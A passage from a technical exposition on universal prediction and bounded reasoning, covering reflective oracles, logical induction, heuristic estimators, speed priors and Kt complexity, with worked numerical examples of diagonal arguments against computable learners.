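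The modified predictor describes its whole class because Kusum stored the class in its forecasts, mostly in those that follow histories the learner will never see. The theorem shows that a nearly optimal predictor can contain this information, but not that good prediction requires it. Kusum leaves open whether the whole class can also be computed from the original ξ, and whether the class contains any dominant predictor from which it cannot be computed.

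### What access to forecasts leaves out

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute ξ's forecasts. But ξ is reliable on every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor is. With a suitable choice of oracle, ξ's forecasts are limit computable, as M's are, so someone who stops the calculation early still doesn't know how far off the result is. Unlike M's forecasts, ξ's can be used by hypotheses in its own class, but they are no easier for a user to compute.

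The class leaves out some hypotheses that can be defined by referring to ξ. The hypercomputer's sequence has a short definition, but no program with O can generate it reliably, because it would have to recognise forecasts of exactly 1/2. The first string to which ξ gives a probability below 2^(−10,000) also has a short definition, but no program of similar length with O can reliably produce it. Dai's argument therefore still applies if short definitions deserve weight whether or not they can be computed. The choice of oracle also adds to the learner's bias, because reflective oracles can give different answers about programs that stall and programs with several consistent outputs.

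Access to forecasts may not give a hypothesis access to the simplicity ranking. To find K(x), a program has to find a program that prints x and confirm that no shorter one does. To check a shorter program, it could query the oracle about a program that outputs 1 if the shorter one prints x and otherwise runs forever. If the shorter program prints x, the oracle must assign probability 1 to that output. If it doesn't, the oracle may still assign probability 1, so its answer need not distinguish the two cases. This rules out the obvious method, but another might work.

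The prior weights raise the same difficulty, because they depend on K and a mixture's forecasts need not determine them. Kusum's modified predictor does not resolve this. The shortest description of a hypothesis from its forecasts has the same length as the shortest oracle program, up to a constant, but this gives no method for finding either length. Kusum's results do not settle whether a program with access to ξ's forecasts could also compute K or the prior weights.

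## Logical induction and a computable reasoner's beliefs about itself

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so a computable reasoner needs another way to handle hypotheses about itself. Such a reasoner can have its own source code and still not know what the code will return, because finding out takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats this ignorance as uncertainty that a reasoner can express in probabilities. The paper's reasoner is an ordinary program that forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs over time.

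### Uncertainty about a known program

We can be unsure what a computer will print for two reasons. We may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss, and then we have to observe something to find out. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have done the calculation, as when the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In that case we can work out the answer just by thinking.

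Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. Whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is even", because implication in logic means only that the first cannot be true while the second is false. Anyone who follows the theory exactly must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

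A logical inductor only approaches these laws. On each day n, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues assigns probabilities to a finite list of sentences and gives every other sentence probability 0. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability it gives the sentence φ on day n. The algorithm also receives theorems from a slow *deductive process*. For example, on day n this process might release every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The algorithm's task is to give theorems high probabilities well before their proofs arrive.

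### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and on day n anyone can buy or sell shares at Pₙ(φ) dollars each. A *trader* is a program that outputs a strategy every day. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy has a formula that calculates how many shares to buy or sell from the prices up to and including that day's.

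A trader's program must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. The strategy's formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price can't make the trader jump from buying to selling.

Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader's shares are valued in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of truth values that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

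If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day, its possible losses stop growing when the deductive process releases the theorem, and it then gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents together cost $5, and once the process releases "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

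A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. This criterion relaxes an older standard, used to argue for the laws of probability, that rational people should never accept a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The older standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can construct such bets. Logical induction requires protection only against bookmakers who work in polynomial time.

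### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm simulates a large group of traders and chooses each day's prices in response to what they are about to do.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program does not issue a valid strategy in time, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list, and trader k starts trading on day k.
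2. **Cap their budgets.** For every whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down any trade that could push the copy's losses past b in a plausible world, and stops the copy for good once the original trader could have lost b.
3. **Combine them.** It adds up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is a single trader.
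4. **Find the prices.** It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades in any world.

The prices and the trades depend on each other, but continuity ensures that some prices are consistent with the trades they produce. Suppose the combined trader deals in only one sentence and buys 2 × (0.7 − price) shares, so that it buys below 0.7 and sells above. An adjustment rule adds the number of shares bought to the price, or subtracts the number sold, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A price of 0.4 becomes 1, because the trader buys 0.6 shares, but a price of 0.7 stays where it is. For any continuous strategy, however many sentences it covers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader only buys at $1 or sells at $0, if it trades at all, so it cannot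 profit in any world. The search only has to find a list of fractions close enough to these prices.

The combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so it gains less than $1 in total. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its capped copies would also gain without limit. The other copies can lose the combined trader at most $2 altogether, because each can lose only its own budget times its weight. The combined trader would then gain without limit, contradicting the $1 limit on its total gain.

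This proof shows that if trader k never risks losing as much as b dollars, then it gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from day k onwards. The traders' weights, which are part of this reasoner's inductive bias, thus limit how much each trader can gain, much as a hypothesis's weight in a mixture limits its advantage over the mixture in log loss.

### Learning ahead of proof

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the no-exploitation criterion as a single standard for bounded reasoners, from which all the other properties follow. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, no matter how long the proofs are. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the sentences "its output on n is 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write but slow to check. If their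 prices stayed low, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying a share and waiting for the proof. The reasoner therefore learns to believe the nth sentence by day n, even if its proof arrives a billion days later.

When no efficient trader can find a pattern in which sentences of such a sequence are true, the prices approach the fraction of the sentences that are true. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict certain extremely distant digits of π, the reasoner gives each about a 10% probability of being a 7.

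The price of each sentence also converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices P∞ satisfy the laws of probability exactly. They can also predict bits if we represent the bits with new symbols that do not appear in the axioms. P∞ then dominates Solomonoff's prior M, but M does not dominate P∞, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and M gives that set probability zero. However, P∞ is only limit computable, so on any given day the reasoner has only an approximation to these prices.

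### Beliefs about current prices

Since the algorithm is a program, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. The introspection theorem covers statements of the form "today's price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ". The sentences φₙ must be quick to write, and the bounds may depend continuously on the prices. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, for which:

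- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

For example, if the price of φₙ is 0.8 on every day, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that the price is between 0.7 and 0.9. The theorem guarantees nothing about a price within δₙ of a bound. Such a price is still a definite number, unlike a reflective oracle's randomised answers, but the reasoner may be unsure which side of the bound it falls on.

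### "My price on day n is below 0.5"

The diagonal lemma, the counterpart in logic of Kleene's recursion theorem, supplies a sentence χₙ for each n that is provably equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5". Every price makes the sentence definitely true or false, and at every price there is a trade worth at least half a dollar a share:

| Price of χₙ on day n | Truth of χₙ | Winning trade | Profit per share |
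|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | true | buy | $0.60 |
| 0.49 | true | buy | $0.51 |
| 0.50 | false | sell | $0.50 |
| 0.60 | false | sell | $0.60 |

Suppose the price were 0.4 or lower on infinitely many days. A trader could exploit this by buying a full share at 0.4 or below, nothing at 0.45 or above, and a fraction that decreases continuously in between. It never holds more than one unsettled share. After day n, the deductive process eventually proves χₙ by calculating the price and confirming that it was below 0.5. The share then pays $1, and the trader can buy again. It earns at least 55 cents on each share and never has more than 45 cents at stake, so its gains have no limit.

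If the price were 0.6 or higher on infinitely many days, a trader could sell instead. The sentences would be false, so the trader would keep at least 55 cents for every share it sold. The same argument works with 0.499 and 0.501, so the price must eventually enter any interval around 0.5 and stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every fraction p between 0 and 1, the price of "my price on day n is below p" tends to p.

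No trader can collect the profits in the table at prices very near 0.5, because doing so would require buying at every price below 0.5 and selling at 0.5, and a continuous strategy can't switch so abruptly. The price can't stay at exactly 0.5 either, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader that kept selling shares would win each time. The price must sometimes be just below 0.5 and sometimes at or just above it, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. The proportion of true sentences repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one half. With p = 0.8, the price looks about 80% likely to be slightly low and 20% likely to be slightly high.

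The truth values of χ₁, χ₂, … form the kind of sequence that Putnam used against computable learners. The reasoner never learns to predict them, and its log loss is about one bit on each. Putnam's argument doesn't rule out logical induction, because logical induction doesn't require the reasoner to learn every computable pattern, only those that an efficient trader could exploit.

This also shows that a logical inductor's prices cannot be computed in polynomial time. If a program could compute the price of χₙ in polynomial time, it could determine whether χₙ is true and output whichever of "χₙ" and "not χₙ" holds. Those outputs would be a sequence of theorems generated in polynomial time, so their prices would have to approach 1. But the prices of χₙ and its negation both approach 0.5.

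### Trust in later beliefs

The reasoner can also consider what it will believe on a later day f(n). The function f must be computable in time polynomial in its own value, which still allows f(n) to be as late as 2^n. Today's price for φₙ approaches the reasoner's current expectation of its price on day f(n). If the price were 0.3 today and the reasoner expected it to be 0.8 on day f(n), a trader could buy now and sell then.

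The self-trust theorem goes further. Let sₙ be 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most pₙ, and 1 if it exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Write Eₙ for the reasoner's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then

Eₙ(φₙ · sₙ) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(sₙ) − eₙ, where eₙ tends to zero.

Roughly, the reasoner now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 95% on the assumption that it will later give φₙ a probability above 95%. This reading requires dividing by Eₙ(sₙ), so it is informative only when the reasoner thinks the later belief is reasonably likely. If Eₙ(sₙ) is 0.001 and the error is 0.01, the inequality does not constrain this conditional probability.

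sₙ must rise gradually. Let φₙ be the sentence "the reasoner's price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, then φₙ is false, and a reasoner that deferred completely to its later self would be mistaken. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in general but recognises that this paradox will make them wrong, so it gives φₙ a probability near zero on the assumption that the later price is 0.5 or more. On the vaguer assumption that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability of about one half.

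### Beliefs about the reasoner's own bias

The algorithm's bias consists of the order of the traders, their weights, and the axioms behind the deductive process. Sentences of arithmetic can describe how each of these is defined. For example, the copy of trader n with budget n has a weight of 2^(−2n), so the sentence stating this is a theorem, and the reasoner's price for it tends to 1.

The reasoner can also form beliefs about the consequences of its bias before working them out. For example, the sentence "the copy of trader n with a budget of $1 will have stopped by day 2^n" is quick to write for each n, but checking it requires simulating the market for a very long time. If all of these sentences are true, the reasoner comes to expect the nth one by day n. If 30% of them are true and no efficient method can pick out a group with a different share of true sentences, the prices it gives them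 approach 0.3.

The reasoner's beliefs about the simplicity ranking go beyond what Chaitin's theorem allows a formal system to prove. In the earlier example, the axioms cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is above 5,030. They do prove, by counting, that fewer than 2^5,031 strings have a complexity of 5,030 or less. Since the limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability, the prices of "K(x) ≤ 5,030", added up over all million-bit strings x, cannot exceed 2^5,031. There are 2^1,000,000 such strings, so the average price is at most 2^(−994,969). For nearly every million-bit string, the reasoner therefore becomes almost certain in the limit that the string's complexity is above 5,030.

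Another theorem shows that a logical inductor does not become completely certain of a sentence φ that its axioms leave undecided. The limiting price of φ is below 1 unless the axioms prove φ, and above 0 unless they refute it. The distance from 0 and 1 is at least C·2^(−K(φ)), where K(φ) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. The limiting prices of every logical inductor therefore reflect a preference for short descriptions, even though simplicity is not part of the logical induction criterion.

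Similarly, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the reasoner comes to believe by day n that its own axioms give no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer. But the probability it assigns to "these axioms are consistent", with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because consistent axioms of this kind neither prove nor refute that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can become certain of every true generalisation from its instances.

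None of these theorems gives the reasoner a way to change the weights. A trader's capped copies may run out of money, but the weight formula 2^(−k−b) is the same every day, and the price-setting step uses the trades but not the reasoner's beliefs about its traders. The theorems guarantee that beliefs about the bias become accurate, but they don't establish whether the bias was good.

### How long the guarantees take

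The theorems describe what happens eventually, so they are compatible with any behaviour on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The introspection property has the same limitation, since it covers sequences of sentences and does not guarantee anything about a single belief on a given day.

No program can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose one could take any sentence and any tolerance, and name a day after which the sentence's probability would stay within that tolerance of 1 if the axioms proved it. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its probability against smaller and smaller tolerances. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its probability eventually stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so for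 a small enough tolerance we would find it outside the tolerance after the named day. This would decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do.

That is a partial defence, because it shows that no better-designed inductor could avoid the problem. But it rules out only a waiting time that works for all sentences, and there may be useful guarantees for narrower classes. The bound on traders' profits already gives one for a known list of traders. Suppose the trader that buys χₙ when the price is low is 20th in the list. It never risks losing as much as $1, so it gains less than 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. It gains at least 55 cents on each share, so it can buy at most about 11.4 million shares. The bound therefore allows a great many mistakes, and it doesn't count the ones the market makes while the trader waits for proofs.

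### Running time and the order of the traders

*New paper* (2016), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient. The price search goes through every possible list of fractions and tests each one against every assignment of truth values to the sentences in the combined trade. With only 100 sentences, there can be 2^100 assignments to test for each list. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and add that the algorithm has no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

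They reply that the definition of an efficient trader can be adjusted. Limiting traders to n² steps, for instance, would allow faster inductors that notice fewer patterns. But by the argument from χₙ, a market that has to withstand all polynomial-time traders can't itself run in polynomial time.

The algorithm's early prices also depend on the order of the traders. If programs are listed by length, a 20-bit program comes after about a million others and gets a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000), compared with 2^(−20) in Solomonoff's prior. The algorithm also works with other computable weights, including less extreme ones, and the theorems hold for every logical inductor, whatever its list. Defenders of M give much the same answer about the choice of universal machine, and both answers have the same weakness, because finite-time behaviour still depends on an arbitrary choice. Two logical inductors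 agree in the limit on everything the axioms settle, but no theorem guarantees that they agree on the rest.

### Estimates that respond to arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a reasoner whose beliefs are coherent at every stage, not just in the limit. Their *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, though further arguments may overturn it.

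The main kind of argument they want the reasoner to accept treats two things as independent until someone finds a connection. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2, or about 5,200 pairs up to a million. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and so more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method gives the same first estimate for "x and x + 1 are both prime", but one of those two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

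Two of the properties Christiano and colleagues want are that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and that an estimator respects proofs. Together these imply that if the arguments include a proof of a quantity's value, the estimate must equal that value. This holds even when the quantity depends on the estimator's own guesses. For example, let X be 1 if the estimator's guess for X without any arguments is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If that guess is 0.5, then X is 0. A record of the calculation proves this, so an estimator given the record as an argument must change its guess to 0. There is no contradiction, because X depends only on the guess made without arguments.

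The same reasoning shows that no set of arguments can prove the value of every quantity. Let Y be 1 if the guess for Y, given a particular set S, is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If S contained a proof that Y is 0, the guess would be 0, which would make Y 1. Likewise, a proof that Y is 1 would make Y 0. So S cannot contain a correct proof of Y's value, although a larger set can. Similarly, a logical inductor cannot determine χₙ on day n but can do so later by calculating the price it had given χₙ on day n.

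Christiano and colleagues list six properties and know of no estimator that has all of them. They do not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they expect that valid arguments will sometimes make a good estimator's guess worse.

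## What a limit on computing time changes

The guarantees for M and for reflective oracles concern learners with unlimited computing time, and those for logical inductors hold only eventually. A learner with a deadline needs a policy for hypotheses that are short but slow to run. It can stop every hypothesis after a fixed number of steps, or keep the slow ones and give them less weight. Either policy produces a *time-bounded prior*. Penalizing slowness weakens Dai's argument from Berry's paradox, but Putnam's diagonal argument still applies under both policies.

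### Charging for time

Kolmogorov complexity treats a program that finishes in a second and an equally long one that takes a trillion years as equally simple. Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to output x. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so a million steps add about 20 bits.

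Unlike K, Kt is computable, by running programs in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length(p)) steps, and x appears in phase i exactly when Kt(x) is at most i. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) calculates that the first k phases take 2^(k+1)·(k − 1) + 2 steps in total, so thirty phases take about 62 billion steps.

A learner that measures simplicity by Kt avoids Chaitin's limit on proof, but the proofs can take a huge amount of computation. In the earlier example, the axioms could not prove that any particular string had a K above 5,030. If a string's Kt is above 5,030, this can be proved by running 5,030 phases and noting that the string has not appeared, which takes about 2^5,043 steps.

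Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, the *speed prior*, uses the same phases, giving phase i a weight of 2^(−i). Within a phase, each program p that outputs x contributes 2^(−length(p)). He had already derived this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) from the postulate that the total probability of all data nobody can compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

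Up to a constant factor, the speed prior is the sum of 2^(−2·length(p))/t(p, x) over the programs that output x, so it counts length twice. Filan and colleagues propose a variant, here called the Kt prior, that counts length once:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p))/t(p, x) over all programs p that output x

A 100-bit program that takes a million steps contributes 2^(−100) to M, about 2^(−120) to the Kt prior and about 2^(−220) to Schmidhuber's.

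### What the speed priors can learn

M's regret against a program never exceeds a constant, but under the Kt prior the bound grows with the logarithm of the program's running time. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n³ steps to write the first n bits of a sequence. The Kt prior's log loss on those bits is at most 100 + 3 log₂ n, so a learner that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most 160 mistakes in the first million bits and 220 in the first trillion. With M, it would make at most 100, however long the sequence. If the program instead takes 2^n steps, the bound is 100 + n bits. Assigning each bit probability 1/2 loses only n bits, so the bound no longer guarantees any learning.

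Filan and colleagues also prove a result for random data. If an efficient program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, the learner's expected extra loss over n steps is at most 2D + 2√(L·D). L is the expected loss of someone who knows the source, and D grows no faster than log n. For example, if L is 250,000 and D is 100, the extra loss is at most 10,200, or about 4%. Their proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior, because that prior counts length twice, which squares the probability it gives to random data, and they suspect the result fails there too.

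In this table, "polynomial" means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data.

| | Kt prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a sequence that a program generates in polynomial time | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Random data from an efficient source | bound proved | open |
| Time to approximate the prior on any string | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential |
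| Time along a sequence generated in polynomial time | at most exponential | polynomial |
| Polynomial time on every string | impossible | impossible |

The Kt prior takes far longer to approximate than Schmidhuber's prior because it gives more weight to long, fast programs. Suppose we want to estimate a string's probability to within 10% when that probability is about one in a million. After k phases, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to the string's probability under Schmidhuber's prior, so 24 phases, or about 770 million steps, are enough. For the Kt prior, Filan and colleagues can bound the missing probability only by 2/(k + 1), so their method needs about 21 million phases, each more than twice as long as the one before.

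A speed prior also makes an assumption about the world, because it assigns lower probability to data that took a long time to produce. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computational limits. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the natural sciences tacitly assume simple, efficient mechanisms. A learner that adopts a speed prior because it is easier to compute still makes this assumption about the world.

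### The cost of including oneself

The difficulty is easy to see when each hypothesis has a fixed limit on computing time. Calculations in this subsection without a citation are illustrations, not published results.

Suppose a learner mixes the forecasts of all 2^20 programs that are 20 bits long, giving each a weight of 2^(−20) and allowing each a million steps per forecast. Running them all takes about 10^12 steps. That is about a million times the limit for a single program, so the mixture is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

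No program, even one that avoids running every hypothesis, can compute the same mixture in so few bits and steps that there is room to add an instruction to write the less likely bit. With that instruction, it would be a diagonal program within both limits, and so one of the learner's hypotheses. By dominance, the learner could then never lose more than 20 bits on its output. But the learner loses at least one bit on each symbol, which is a contradiction after 21 symbols.

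The diagonal program is only slightly slower than the learner. It computes the learner's forecast, which takes 10^12 steps, and then needs perhaps a hundred more to compare two probabilities and write a bit. The learner therefore has a blind spot that begins just above its own computing budget. Hypotheses that take between a million and 10^12 steps are also missing from the mixture, although the mixture may happen to predict some of their sequences well.

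More computing time changes which diagonal program defeats a learner. If the original diagonal program is 500 bits long, a second learner that mixes all 500-bit programs, with a limit of 10^13 steps each, will learn its sequence with at most 500 bits of log loss. By the direct method, each of the second learner's forecasts takes about 10^163 steps, and a diagonal program that runs for slightly more steps than that defeats it.

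This gap can be easy to miss if "efficient" means only "in polynomial time". Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time. It learns every source that runs within a chosen polynomial time limit and whose program uses only a logarithmic number of bits. If the hypotheses each read 2 log₂ n bits and take n³ steps, there are about n² of them, and running them all takes about n⁵ steps. The predictor's running time is still polynomial, but it exceeds the n³ limit set for the hypotheses. The speed priors don't require choosing a polynomial in advance, but they can't be computed in polynomial time.

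Filan and colleagues prove this last point by diagonalisation. If a program could approximate either prior in polynomial time, the diagonal program would run in polynomial time too, and the prior would have to learn its sequence.

A penalty for time differs from a fixed limit in one respect. Both speed priors are computable, so their diagonal programs are on the list of hypotheses and have positive weight. Let D be the diagonal program for the Kt prior, d its length, and t the number of steps it takes to write n bits. The Kt prior gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−d)/t. Since it gave each bit at most one half, their probability is also at most 2^(−n). So

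t ≥ 2^(n − d).

If D is 500 bits long, computing its first thousand bits takes at least 2^500 steps. For the first n bits, D's length and time penalty together always come to at least n bits, which is what a fair coin loses. D is one of the learner's hypotheses, but it always runs so slowly that the time penalty cancels the value of its forecasts. M's diagonal program, by contrast, fails to make forecasts because it stalls.

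Self-simulation has a similar limitation. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* points out that an observer in a world produced by running all programs could build a machine that also runs all programs, and that this machine need only be slower by a constant factor. The inner simulation still lags behind the outer one, so it cannot produce the outer one's next result in advance.

### The improbable integer again

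For a prior P computed by a 1,000-bit program, Dai's argument used the smallest integer x to which P gives a probability below 2^(−10,000). A program of about 1,100 bits finds x by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on. The following estimate of x's Kt is again a rough calculation, not a published result.

The search can take up to 2^10,000 evaluations of P. Even if each evaluation took only one step, the running time would add 10,000 bits, bringing Kt to about 11,100. A program that contains x in binary needs about 10,000 bits for the digits, 30 to mark where they end and fewer than 20 for the time to print them. The search is therefore no better than writing x out.

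Finding x early doesn't help either. Reaching x takes about x evaluations, which add a time penalty of log₂ x bits, roughly the number needed to write out the digits of x. The 1,100 bits for P and the search come on top of that. A learner that penalizes computing time can therefore give x about the same tiny probability that P does, and the 8,900-bit advantage disappears.

The objection can apply again if P has a structure that permits a faster search. For example, let P(k) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These probabilities add up to 1 and decrease as k grows, and the first one below 2^(−10,000) is P(2^5,000 − 1). We can find the integer 2^5,000 − 1 in about 10,000 evaluations by doubling a guess until it is too large and then repeatedly halving the range. Its binary form is 5,000 1s. P gives this integer far too little probability even by the standard of Kt.

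With a time penalty, the argument is no longer a general objection to every computable prior. A short definition of an integer to which P gives too little probability is not enough, because a critic must also find a fast way to compute that integer. The program in the diagonal objection runs the predictor once per bit and needs no long search, so a time penalty can remove this objection only by also excluding programs about as fast as the predictor.

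### Proving facts about a prior

*Running* a prior means calculating its forecasts. A bounded hypothesis can also *reason about* a prior by establishing facts about its forecasts without calculating them.

Proof sometimes takes much less computing time than calculation. The diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule is 101010…, and one proof covers every position. After equal numbers of 1s and 0s the rule forecasts one half, and after one extra 1 it forecasts slightly more. A hypothesis that alternates 1 and 0 therefore contradicts Laplace's rule forever without running it.

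Dominance can be used to prove facts about much larger mixtures. If "every bit is 1" has weight 2^(−20), the mixture's total log loss on a run of 1s is at most 20 bits, so the mixture gives the next 1 a probability below 0.9 at most 131 times, however long the run. A program could use this fact even if the mixture takes 10^12 steps to run. But the shortcut argument shows that no program within the learner's own limits could extend such proofs into a fast method for finding the less likely bit after every history.

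A logical inductor can assign probabilities to such facts before they are proved, but its guarantees apply only eventually, so they may not yet hold when a hypothesis has to make a prediction.

### Estimating complexity

If a program could estimate how simple each continuation of the data is, it could predict without running every hypothesis. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents a theorem of this kind, which assumes an efficient randomised method for distinguishing strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program, even a slow one. With such a method, an efficient learner can forecast any source whose program has s bits and runs in t steps, given enough data.

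The efficient learner's guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the source takes 100 bits to describe, and the learner should be within 0.1 of the true probabilities on all but a tenth of the steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an unbounded learner using Solomonoff's method needs about 100,000 observations, while the efficient learner's bound is about 10^13. The efficient learner's running time is also a polynomial in t rather than t itself, so the program that generates its diagonal sequence is slower than the sources it is guaranteed to learn.

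Nobody knows whether the required method exists. Such a method would undermine modern cryptography, which relies on *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that efficient universal prediction is impossible if and only if one-way functions exist. Both are also equivalent to the claim that every efficient program misjudges the time-bounded complexity of a noticeable share of random strings.

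Under the same assumption, *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) constructs data with short, fast programs that no efficient search can find. A generator stretches a random seed of ℓ bits into ℓ² bits that look patternless. With ℓ = 1,000, a fast program of little more than 1,000 bits produces a million bits of data. An efficient search has almost no chance of finding even a fast program of 500,000 bits. The result is asymptotic, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

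M would lose little more than 1,000 bits on such data, because the program with its seed is one of M's hypotheses. An efficient learner would lose nearly a million bits, about as much as a learner that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. So if one-way functions exist, the gap between bounded and unbounded learners can arise with an ordinary source, not only with hypotheses about the learner.

Less is known about Kt itself. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports a proof, with no unproved assumptions, that no efficient randomised program can estimate a variant of Kt that allows programs to toss coins. It calls the corresponding result for the original Kt a "notorious open problem". A learner can always find Kt by running the phases in order, but this takes more than 10^32 steps when the complexity is only 100 bits.

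### Drawing samples

Drawing data at random from a prior can be much easier than calculating the prior's forecasts. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a sampler for the speed prior. The sampler tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs the universal machine, and whenever the machine needs an input bit, the sampler tosses the coin and halves the remaining time. Most runs are short, but the average running time is infinite, because a limit of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so every value of i adds one step to the average.

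Voitovych and colleagues construct a universal distribution for all processes that a program can sample within a chosen time limit. If the shortest such program for a process is K bits long, the universal distribution's log loss exceeds the process's by at most K + 2 log₂ K bits plus a constant. When K is 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Sampling the universal distribution takes polynomially more time than the limit allows, so it too falls outside the class it covers.

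To forecast, we need samples that agree with the data so far. If the distribution gives the observed string a probability of 2^(−300), we would have to draw about 2^300 samples to get one that begins with it. Voitovych and colleagues explain that no efficient shortcut exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. If one did, we could observe the first part of a pseudorandom generator's output and sample the rest, which would expose its hidden pattern.

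Samples can still help with a different task. Voitovych and colleagues study a learner that must give a yes-or-no label to a new item in each round. A fixed rule determines the correct labels. It belongs to a known class with a limited *VC dimension* d, a measure of how many distinctions the rules in the class can make. The learner draws whole sequences of items in advance and uses them to choose among the rules. It can learn to label the items even when it cannot efficiently forecast the process that generates them.

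The bound on its mistakes is about d log T + d·2^(K + 2 log₂ K), where T is the number of rounds. The second term is roughly 100,000 times d for K = 10, and for K = 1,000 it is finite but larger than any practical number of rounds. A slower method, whose running time is exponential in T, replaces this term with one proportional to K. For a hypothesis about a learner, samples can thus show what the learner's prior expects before any data, but they do not generally reveal the forecast that the hypothesis would need to contradict the learner's next guess.

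### Practical learners as approximations to M

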